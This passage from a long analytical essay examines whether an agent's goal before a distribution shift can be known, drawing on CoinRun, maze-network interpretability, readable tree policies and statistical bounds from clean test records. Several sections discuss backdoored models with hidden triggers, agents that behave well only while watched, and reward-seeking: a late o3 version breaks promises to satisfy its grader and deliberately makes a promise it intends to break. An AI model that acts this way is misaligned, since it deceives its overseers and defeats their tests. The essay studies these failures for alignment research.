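Requiring developers to declare the range before they see the results prevents them from drawing it around the successes, but the range also has to cover the situations in which people will use the agent. Otherwise, a CoinRun developer could have declared "levels from our generator" in good faith, and the agent would have passed. If the developer of the invented agent had expected the coin to be moved in a tenth of levels, he would have had to call the agent misaligned on the declared range before anyone moved a coin.

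This requirement calls for a forecast, which can be wrong. In the discussion of *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, one participant suggested defining an agent's goal over a "perturbation set", a term from robustness research for a collection of possible environments in which researchers try to improve the worst result. Another participant doubted that such a set would contain the shift that mattered in the real world. This participant thought there would at least have to be some statement that the set was broad, and suspected that people who could formulate that statement properly might end up framing the whole problem differently.

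The indexed verdict doesn't remove that difficulty. But if the developer records the range, people can argue about what is missing from it, which they can't do if the developer just says "aligned".

For the same reason, nobody should drop the index once it has been declared. People often omit such qualifiers in ordinary speech. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who says that arsenic is poisonous usually means poisonous to humans, while in a conversation about dogs or birds the same word would refer to a different disposition. The omission does no harm when speaker and listener have the same creature in mind. But a developer who calls an agent aligned may be thinking of the test levels, while a customer will naturally think of the customer's own business. "Aligned on levels with the coin at the right-hand end" is clumsy, but it leaves less room for that misunderstanding.

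### What an indexed verdict predicts

Critics can also complain that the verdict predicts nothing new. This is fair if we wait for the results and then call the agent aligned where it succeeded and misaligned where it failed, because that only restates the results. Declaring the range in advance largely answers the complaint. The verdict then implies that the agent will do about as well on further levels of the same kind. In the invented example, the two success rates also imply that the agent will get about 87% of the coins if someone moves one coin in five. People can test this prediction, and the agent might do worse.

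Unlike the two rates, the claim that the agent's goal is to go right can be used to predict what the agent would do in kinds of levels that nobody has tried. It implies, for example, that the agent would leave behind a coin to the left of the starting point. A correct statement of an agent's goal is therefore more informative than a list of ranges with a success rate for each, however many ranges the list includes.

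The two can be combined. After Harris gave up on a single internal objective that holds everywhere, he proposed attaching goals to ranges. An experimenter would run every experiment that a given range allows, then look for goals that fit the agent's behavior, excluding complete indifference, which fits any behavior. If some goal fits, the agent coherently pursues a goal on that range. Harris expected the procedure to generally produce a set of candidate goals. On CoinRun's training levels, the set would include both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, so the procedure would not distinguish between them.

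### Good behavior for bad reasons

Models with a hidden trigger and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims are a more serious problem for the time-indexed verdict. The verdict is least plausible for a pretending model that has been waiting to act.

Judging alignment relative to a range of situations works better, provided the range must cover actual use. It then includes messages with the trigger, if users might send them, and times when nobody is watching. The model is misaligned on that range even before it does anything wrong. The requirement to cover actual use is needed even if the developer declares the range in advance, because a developer who didn't know about the trigger could sincerely leave it out.

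Such a model can still pass a standard based on averages. Suppose the trigger appears in one message in 10,000, and the model always responds to it with something terrible. Its behavior is acceptable 99.99% of the time, far above a bar of 95%. An average rate is a reasonable measure for coins, because one missed coin is much like another, but a poor one for a model whose rare failures are grave. For that model, the standard needs a separate limit on each kind of situation or on the harm itself. A defender of the indexed verdict can accept such limits but has to add them to the standard, since neither an advance declaration nor a broader range would supply them. Establishing from tests that a failure is that rare is a further problem.

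Even with these limits, an indexed verdict on behavior doesn't distinguish an agent that pretends to be aligned from one that doesn't. Two agents might both collect every coin in training. One just runs to the right. The other understands that its designers want the coin, doesn't care about it, and plays along while they are looking. Under that verdict, both count as aligned in training and misaligned in some other situations.

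Their designers would need to treat them differently. The designers could probably have corrected the first agent by moving a few of the coins in training, as Langosco and colleagues did. The second agent would collect the moved coins too, as long as it thought someone was checking. Its misbehavior depends on what it believes about its observers, so the designers can't identify the situations where it misbehaves by listing where the coins are. To tell the two agents apart, they would have to find out why each one was collecting coins.

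## Finding out which goal the agent had before the shift

We should ask whether there has to be a reason an agent collected coins before we look for one. According to the indeterminacy verdict, nothing about the CoinRun agent in training settled whether its goal was the coin or the right-hand end of the level. If so, better instruments would not help, because there would be no fact about its goal to detect. The best-known argument of this kind is a philosophical one about addition.

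### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines that he has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" he had always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All his earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. If he had meant quus, he should now answer 5 to stay consistent. The skeptic asks which fact about him shows that he meant plus.

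Kripke rejects the obvious reply that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, partly because a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry a digit still means plus and gets some sums wrong. Even with a complete list of the answers this person would give, we could identify the mistakes only if we already knew which function the person meant.

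CoinRun's training levels correspond to the small sums, and a level with a moved coin corresponds to 68 + 57. The agent's weights answer part of the skeptic's challenge because they already determined how likely the agent was to run past a moved coin. They also leave fewer gaps than a person's dispositions do. The network takes images of a fixed size, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and the weights give a probability for each action in response to every input.

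Mistakes are harder to deal with. When the agent runs into an enemy and dies, we would naturally say it tried to go right and failed. But its behavior fits a stranger goal even better, which is to go right except in the situations where it dies, and to die in those. We reject this goal because it is far more complicated than "go right", which is two words long and predicts the agent's behavior in thousands of levels. A defender of the indeterminacy verdict can reply that a description can be convenient without being the goal the agent had.

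### What one shifted level adds

Prediction does at least separate the two goals that matter most here. Suppose an observer considers only "get the coin" and "go right" and thinks them equally likely. Suppose also, with invented figures, that on a level with a moved coin an agent seeking the coin would skip it with probability 0.05, and an agent going right would skip it with probability 0.9. Each observation then changes the odds in favor of "go right" as follows:

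new odds = old odds × P(behavior | go right) / P(behavior | get the coin)

The ratio is 1 on every training level, so even a million levels would leave the odds unchanged. When the agent skips a moved coin, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, which raises the probability of "go right" to about 95%. A second skipped coin raises it to over 99%. An observer who started out nearly certain that the agent wanted the coin would need only a little more evidence.

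| Evidence so far | Probability of "go right", starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A million training levels | 50% | 1% |
| One moved coin skipped | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Two skipped | 99.7% | 76.6% |
| Three skipped | 99.98% | 98.3% |

The calculation compares only the goals on the observer's list. An agent that wanted the coin but could not recognize one away from the wall would skip moved coins nearly every time, so the figure of 0.05 would be badly wrong for that agent. No amount of evidence can favor "go right" over a goal built like quus, such as "get the coin if it is at the right-hand end, and otherwise go right", because the two call for the same actions on every level and the ratio between them is always 1. Anyone who prefers plain "go right" does so because it is simpler, and has to include that preference in the starting odds.

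It is also unclear whether the skipped coin tells us about the past. The calculation assumes that the agent's goal stayed the same throughout. If it did, a test on Tuesday is evidence about the agent's goal on Monday. If it didn't, the test shows only what the agent pursues on levels with moved coins, and what it will probably do on more of them. Because its weights were fixed, the agent had the same dispositions on both days, but it may not have had the same goal. Tests close to the training conditions are therefore better evidence about the past, because the goal is less likely to have changed between training and the test.

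### Whether goals can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. They criticize, among others, a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it optimizes for that goal. The standard example is a mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese in a maze.

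Their main objection is that goals can have any degree of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. It is generally hard to tell whether a system is directed toward one state of affairs or toward the same state with one more condition, and "the coin at the right-hand end" adds only one condition to "the coin".

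Langosco and colleagues describe their agent in the game with keys and chests as having learned to collect as many keys as possible. But the game also displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those. This behavior made "collect keys" seem less specific, because the agent might have been after anything that looked like a key. No one could have told from its training score which goal it had.

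Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of this kind shows how well a model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. Several descriptions of a system's goal can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. This view is more compatible with the distribution-indexed verdict than it may seem. "It gets the coin" predicted the CoinRun agent's behavior well in training, and "it goes right" predicts it well both in training and after the shift. Someone who accepts both descriptions can still say that the second predicts well in a wider range of conditions.

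The descriptions that remain tied, like "go right" and its quus-like variant, never lead to different predictions. An engineer can accept that tie, because two goals that always lead to the same actions require the same precautions. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, however, are tied only as long as nobody moves the coin.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system does not solve the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that no recognizable trace of the goal remains, though they grant that their choice of classifier may be to blame. The test was also severe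 because the classifier had only the raw weights, while researchers can get more information by observing a network as it runs and intervening in it.

### Moving the coin, the wall and the cheese

In the first follow-up experiments on CoinRun, the agent ran through a permeable wall every time it reached one, which favors "go right" over "go to the wall" as a description of its behavior. But the algorithm had trained two components, an actor and a critic, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different things. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates guide the changes to the actor during training.

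To find out what the critic's value estimates depended on, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the researchers traced which parts of the image influenced the estimate at the end of a level, the wall showed at least as much influence as the coin.

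This result is better evidence of the agent's goal before the shift than the tests with moved coins are, because an image of the end of a level without its coin is very close to what the network saw in training. Even on such images, the coin's presence added nothing to the critic's value estimate. After thousands of levels in which touching the coin was the only source of reward, the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

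The actor's goal differed from the critic's. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back, but the agent kept running. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Which goal the agent had in training therefore depends on whether we mean the actor or the critic. The actor is the better choice, since the critic plays no part in choosing actions after training. The evidence favors a single tendency in the actor before the shift, to go right, perhaps with a weak attraction to coins.

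Other experiments changed the training instead of the test. The failure mostly disappeared when 2% of the coins were placed randomly, and it became rarer still as that share increased. Langosco and colleagues counted a run as this failure only if the agent missed the coin and still reached the end of the level. They separately measured how often agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels, so that they would not mistake clumsiness for a wrong goal.

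Each agent in this series had its own weights, so the fact that so little was enough to correct the behavior doesn't show that the original agent was close to wanting the coin. The experiment shows that the same kind of network can learn to look for coins, and that the original levels provided almost no training pressure to do so. This is evidence about how training produces goals, and only indirect evidence about the goal of an agent that never had the corrected training. The same is true of the maze experiment in which the region that could contain the cheese grew from one network to the next. A later study examined one of those networks much more closely.

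### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The researchers wanted to know whether the choice was random.

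Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, which mattered even after allowing for the number of steps the network would have to walk, as if the network responded to seeing cheese nearby. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

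The researchers then looked for where the network represents the location of the cheese. About halfway through the network, its internal activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. By inspecting these channels, the researchers found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. To check that these 11 guided the network's choices, they replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze. The network's most likely action at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

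Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network past the real cheese to a spot the researchers had chosen. But some spots were hard to steer it to, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found. They also recorded how the network's activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

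The network already had all of this machinery at the end of training. It is therefore probably wrong to say that it had only one of the goals "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" and merely seemed to have the other. During training, heading for the corner would have brought the network close to the cheese, but it would still have had to find the right square among up to 25. Both tendencies were plausibly at work on the same run. If so, the intended goal was one of the network's goals, but it was too weak to prevail when the cheese was far from the corner.

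Looking back, we would have to conclude that this network was partly misaligned all along, which is a less clear-cut verdict than the one on CoinRun. The most direct way to test what goal it had before the shift would be to suppress its response to cheese on ordinary training mazes and measure how often it still finds the cheese.

### A policy that people can read

Neural networks are hard to read because nobody designed their parts. A decision tree is far easier to read because it reaches each decision through a series of if-then conditions that a person can follow from top to bottom (Marton, 2026, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*). *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training such a tree to act in an environment, and uses it to look for goal misgeneralization before any test.

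The environment was a small grid in which the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task consistently, but when the researchers read it, they found that it did little more than avoid lava and keep an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. It had not learned to identify the goal square.

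The researchers predicted from this that the agent would fail elsewhere, and when they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. Neural networks trained on the same task also failed, but nothing about them had revealed the problem beforehand. After the researchers retrained the tree with the goal and the lava in random positions, it included a rule for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and it solved the new levels.

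Earlier methods for producing readable policies mostly trained a neural network first and then built a tree to imitate it. People then read the tree instead of the policy that had learned the task, and the two can differ a good deal. The researchers compared the reward of the trained policy with that of the tree people would read, on a scale where anything above 0.8 counts as a large difference. The difference was about 3.4 for one common method and close to zero for SYMPOL, because SYMPOL trains the same tree that people read.

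This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments about an agent's state before the shift, because it required no shift. It does not show that the agent had the wrong goal, though. The paper describes the failure as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill, and the tree contained two local rules and no destination. "Follow the wall" could count as a goal if we insisted on finding one. The more natural reading is that the agent had no goal in the relevant sense, and that its designers attributed one to it when they saw it reach the right square every time.

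The method has so far worked best on small problems. In a game about landing a spacecraft, SYMPOL scored −57 on average, well ahead of the other readable trees but far behind an ordinary neural network, which scored 241. The grid was a standard test for misgeneralization, so the researchers knew what to look for in the tree. Someone who reads a larger policy without that knowledge may not notice what is missing.

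### Predicting preferences from the training history

An agent's training is also evidence about its goal. If researchers knew which goals a given kind of training tends to produce, they could estimate an agent's goal without examining its internals or exposing it to a shift. In the calculation with the two skipped coins, they could use this knowledge to set the starting odds instead of arbitrarily assuming even odds.

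In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in small mazes, where each object had a color and a shape. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. They then put every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first across 100 episodes. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained on.

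The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices they had left out of the calculation. In 89.7% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This figure measures how consistent the preferences were, not how well the training history predicts them.

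The preferences also followed from the training in recognizable ways. Agents generally chose by shape more than by color. They kept some preference for the first object's features after training moved on to the second, even if the second object lacked those features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new one less, than it otherwise would have.

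To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young built a simple model of how each feature gains value. Leaving aside the small value that features have at the start, the model implies that an agent trained on an object g will value another object h as follows:

V(h) = V(g) × (h · M g) / (g · M g)

Here g and h are lists of ones and zeros that record which features each object has, and M is a table of how strongly training on one feature raises the value of another. With the numbers that Brown and Young fitted to their data, an agent trained only on a red cross should value a blue cross about 63% as much as the red one, and a red ring about 25% as much. So such an agent wants both red things and crosses, but it wants crosses more.

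The full model has 57 adjustable parameters in total for all the agents, of which there were 298 after the researchers added training with distracting objects. It predicted the agents' choices better than every alternative they tried, including one based only on the last stage of training. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also made good predictions about agents trained in two. Ignoring the order of the stages made surprisingly little difference, although order clearly mattered in some cases.

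The most important finding for judging an agent's past goal is that the effects of early training persist. Two agents can finish training on the same object and find it equally reliably, but have different preferences because they started on different objects. This difference would be visible in their full training histories but not in their records from the last stage. This counts against a strong indeterminacy verdict, because the history helps an observer distinguish between goals that fit the agent's recent behavior equally well.

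This information is only statistical, and it may not carry over to other agents. All these agents had the same architecture and learned with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze, and the researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of objects. Even the most prominent pattern in Brown and Young's data is not a safe general rule, because Langosco and colleagues' agent went by color rather than shape in the maze with the yellow gem and the red line.

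### Changing what a language model believes

A language model may do what its developers want because they want it or because it expects a high score, and moving an object cannot show which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. As long as it rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that acts on the developers' wishes.

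The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what different parties prefer, and trained the model further on them. One copy of the model learned, for example, that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy writes in the first style, the measure is

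gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, so they gave the model no example of AI behavior to imitate.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test. In early trials that changed one belief at a time, a model that learned what one party preferred often inferred that the other parties preferred it too, so each copy learned about two parties in direct conflict.

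Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which started from a model that already favored graders.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader on coding style. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

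In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The researchers taught some copies of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught others the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
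|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second task, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. An evaluator who saw the late version only when the model believed that graders reward honesty would have seen a good record, better than the early version's. But the late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it expected the grader to reward.

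Calling the model "misaligned all along" would therefore be too strong for this training run. Its dependence on the grader grew, so a judgment about the late version applies to earlier versions only back to the point where that dependence became strong. The results also don't show that the late version had a single goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a given range of situations. They suggest that the same model might follow a rough sense of what satisfies users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders on coding tasks. They also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks a good score to protect some other goal.

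The CoinRun agent had the same weights in training and in the test, but the documents changed o3's weights. A conclusion about the original model therefore depends on the assumption that the documents changed its beliefs and little else. The researchers did not broadly check this on unrelated tasks, and there are signs of side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. So the individual rates are less reliable than the contrast between early and late versions trained on the same documents. That contrast comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

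### A goal or only a habit

Critics can accept all of these results and still deny that any agent had learned a wrong goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* doubted that anyone could yet show that one had. It quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors on *Goal Misgeneralization*, who said of the system in such an example that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal". She suggested that a system might only be following the wrong rule of thumb.

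CoinRun is vulnerable to this criticism. An agent with only a habit of pressing "right" and jumping over obstacles would also run past coins and through permeable walls. If the agent had nothing more than that habit, the claim that it had the wrong goal in training is false, though it was still disposed to miss moved coins. One possible reply, mentioned in the review, is that a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is inside it. That is a good reason not to use such a system, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the system was pursuing anything before the shift.

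One way to tell a goal from a habit is to change only the system's record of where its target is and see whether its actions change to match. A habit of running right would continue unchanged. The maze network partly passes this test, since editing its record of the cheese's location often sent it along a different route to a different place. The late version of o3 passes in a more worrying way, because it kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers selected for its clarity, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership disapproved of broken commitments, worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer, and made a promise it intended to break.

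No comparable result exists for the CoinRun agent. Its critic's insensitivity to the coin and Trinh and Nguyen's findings leave very little support for the claim that the agent once had the intended goal. But it is still unproven that the agent had a different goal, rather than just a habit that produced the behavior its designers wanted for 100,000 levels.

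## What observed behavior can and cannot certify

Someone deciding whether to use an agent often doesn't need to know whether it has a goal or only a habit, and can ask instead how often it will fail. A record of good behavior can put a firm upper limit on the failure rate in situations like those in the tests. That limit rises quickly once the agent also faces other situations, and if all its situations are new, the record may not limit the failure rate at all.

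### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose an agent with fixed weights plays 3,000 levels, which the generator draws independently, and gets the coin on every one. If p is the agent's probability of failing on a level from this generator, the probability of a clean record on n levels is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a record very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

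(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%.

The 95% describes the test procedure, in which an agent that fails on more than 0.1% of levels has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. This doesn't mean that an agent with a clean record has a 95% chance of failing on 0.1% of levels or fewer, because that chance also depends on how likely a higher failure rate seemed before the test.

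The rule requires fewer assumptions than any other guarantee based on behavior, and none about what goes on inside the agent. If an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right have the same record, they get the same bound, and it is valid for both.

It does need independent trials and an agent chosen before the results are known. Replaying one level 3,000 times would reveal little about other levels. Suppose a developer tests 20 agents on 3,000 levels each, intending to keep any that gets a clean record. If each agent fails on 0.1% of levels, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will get a clean record, so the developer needs fresh trials for any agent that passes.

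Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%, and lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If a model has a hidden trigger that appears in one message in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a test of 3,000 messages will never include it.

### A small share of new situations

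Now suppose that 98% of the agent's work resembles the tests and 2% doesn't. The record gives no information about the 2%, so the only safe assumption is that the agent might fail every time there. If b is the bound from the tests and u is the share of new situations, then

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − u) × b + u

With b at 0.1% and u at 2%, this comes to 0.098% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the untested part, so more tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

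| Evidence | Bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 3,000 clean trials, 2% of use untested | 2.1% |
| 30,000 clean trials, 2% untested | 2.01% |
| 3,000 clean trials, 1% untested | 1.1% |
| 3,000 clean trials, plus 100 clean trials of the situations that make up the other 2% | 0.16% |

The 100 extra trials put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate in the new situations, and 3% of 2% is 0.06%. This figure multiplies two bounds, each with 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

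The bound is a worst case. With the same record, Shah and colleagues' agent that learned to collect coins anywhere would get the same 2.1% bound as an agent that ignores coins, although it would do much better on the new levels.

Some kinds of level can also appear in the tests but be more common in use. If no kind is more than five times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use can be at most five times as high, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. This calculation doesn't work for a kind of level that never came up in the tests, so its whole share of the levels in use has to count as possible failures.

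These calculations require someone to know u. A developer who had never thought about where the coin was would have estimated u as zero.

### Predicting a decision after a shift

When every situation is new, the mixture bound is 100%, so any guarantee has to come from assumptions about the agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes the strong assumption that the agent has an internal model of the world and chooses whichever decision the model predicts will have the best results. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. An observer knows the circumstances, decisions and results from training, but not the agent's model.

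Many models fit the same training record, and they may predict different results after a shift. An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative has a better expected result under every model that fits. Bellot and colleagues measure this with the preference gap, which is the expected result of one decision minus that of a second, as predicted by the agent's model. If the smallest gap across all fitting models is above zero, the agent will not choose the second decision.

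When a shift fixes some circumstance at a known value, an exact condition can be derived that an observer can check from the training record. The condition is easier to meet if the circumstance often had that value in training.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and patients fall into five equally common types. The observer sees patients' blood pressure and results but not their types.

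| Type | Blood pressure | Good result with treatment 0 | Good result with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Two-fifths of patients had a blood pressure of 1 without the drug, so the record covers them. All of them do well with treatment 1 and half do well with treatment 0, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in favor of treatment 1.

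Nobody has observed the other three-fifths with a blood pressure of 1. In the model least favorable to treatment 1, they all do well with treatment 0 and none do well with treatment 1. The guaranteed preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore

0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

The model least favorable to treatment 0 reverses this, so the guaranteed gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is

−0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8

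Neither number is positive, so the observer can't exclude either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data exactly but predict different outcomes for the new patients. In one, 80% of them do well with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In the other, 40% do well with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. Most people would have expected the AI to keep choosing treatment 1, because it worked better in training both overall and among patients with a blood pressure of 1.

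With a different training population, the observer could have been sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. If a share s of patients had already had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates, the guaranteed gap for treatment 1 would have been 0.5s − (1 − s), which is positive when s is above two-thirds.

Weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. In Bellot and colleagues' calculation, the gaps fall to −0.55 and −0.88 if the agent's model may be slightly wrong about the training environment. If the agent has its own idea of a good result but counts at least 90% of the truly good results as good, the gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the agent's goal relates to the intended one, both gaps fall to −1, and an observer cannot tell from the record which treatment the agent will prefer. An observer who suspects goal misgeneralization but does not know which proxy the agent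 learned is in this position.

The observer also has to know what the shift is. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some circumstance will change, not how, no training record can rule out any decision. Partial information may not be enough either. For example, if the new patients are older and 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, the gaps are guaranteed only to be at least −0.55 and −1.

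These limits apply to people who can only observe an agent's behavior. A developer with a copy of the CoinRun agent can take a few minutes to move the coin, run the agent, and see what it does. The theorems matter more when a test would be too risky, as with Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, or when nobody can reproduce the new conditions beforehand.

### Several agents with the same perfect record

Bellot and colleagues start from a trained agent, while Friedl and colleagues ask which agents the training could have produced. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, CoinRun's training was roughly ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level, because the same policies were best for both goals.

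Their Lemma 1 concerns training that may produce any agent that is optimal by the training objective on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between that objective and a rival one, and pursuing the rival goes very badly on some other distribution, then the training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues the rival objective everywhere. In training, this agent is optimal by the rival objective and, because of the ambiguity, by the training objective too. The training may therefore produce it, and it will do very badly on the other distribution.

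The lemma shows only that such an agent is possible, not how likely it is. It would still hold even if the training method produced the intended agent nearly every time.

Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to prove a theorem about honesty. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely to be true. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, an agent that answers honestly and an agent that predicts the evaluator's opinion give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so even faultless feedback may produce either one.

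If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions, every agent that is fully capable by the training objective will be dishonest, because repeating those mistakes scores higher than correcting them.

The usual remedy for CoinRun is to move the coin during training, which the designers could do because they always knew where it was. A similar remedy is hard to apply in Friedl and colleagues' example of a model that judges computer code, because the engineer can't supply correct labels for the bugs that would distinguish the two goals.

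According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based on feedback and behavior alone is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem also assumes that training is indifferent between equally capable agents, a condition the abstract omits. Friedl and colleagues define training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either.

So the theorem might not apply to developers who know more, for example that agents retain some preference for the first object they trained on, as Brown and Young found. If developers knew that a certain kind of training nearly always produced agents that answer honestly, they could be fairly confident in an agent, though not certain, even if its record fitted both goals. Knowledge of training biases can also lower confidence, as in CoinRun, where training apparently favored running to the right.

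Evidence from inside the network could help too. Two agents may give the same answers even though one represents whether the code is correct and the other represents what the engineer thinks of it. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use interpretability methods to give feedback during training. An agent might then learn to satisfy the method without becoming honest, so it would be safer to keep some of this evidence out of training and use it only to check the agent.

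### Assumptions that allow a guarantee

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that certifying alignment across open-ended use is generally infeasible, partly because checking systems against specifications quickly becomes too hard to compute. It allows that narrower problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out some of those conditions. They wanted a short set of questions, like a driving test, that any agent could take and only aligned agents would pass.

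Under one definition, an agent is aligned to within ε if, from every state of a specified environment, its expected total reward by the human's standards is at most ε below the best possible. This makes explicit where the agent must meet the standard. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

If a tester can only watch the agent's actions, no finite test can establish exact alignment. Brown and colleagues prove this with an agent that acts at random. If one action in four is right, this agent has about a one in a million chance of passing a ten-question test, and a longer test makes passing by luck less likely but never impossible. The rule of three has the same limitation, because its upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n, which never reaches zero.

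An exact guarantee becomes possible under three assumptions:

- The agent is rational, which means that it always takes an action that is best according to some reward function.
- The human knows their own reward function.
- Both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, such as the type of square the agent is on.

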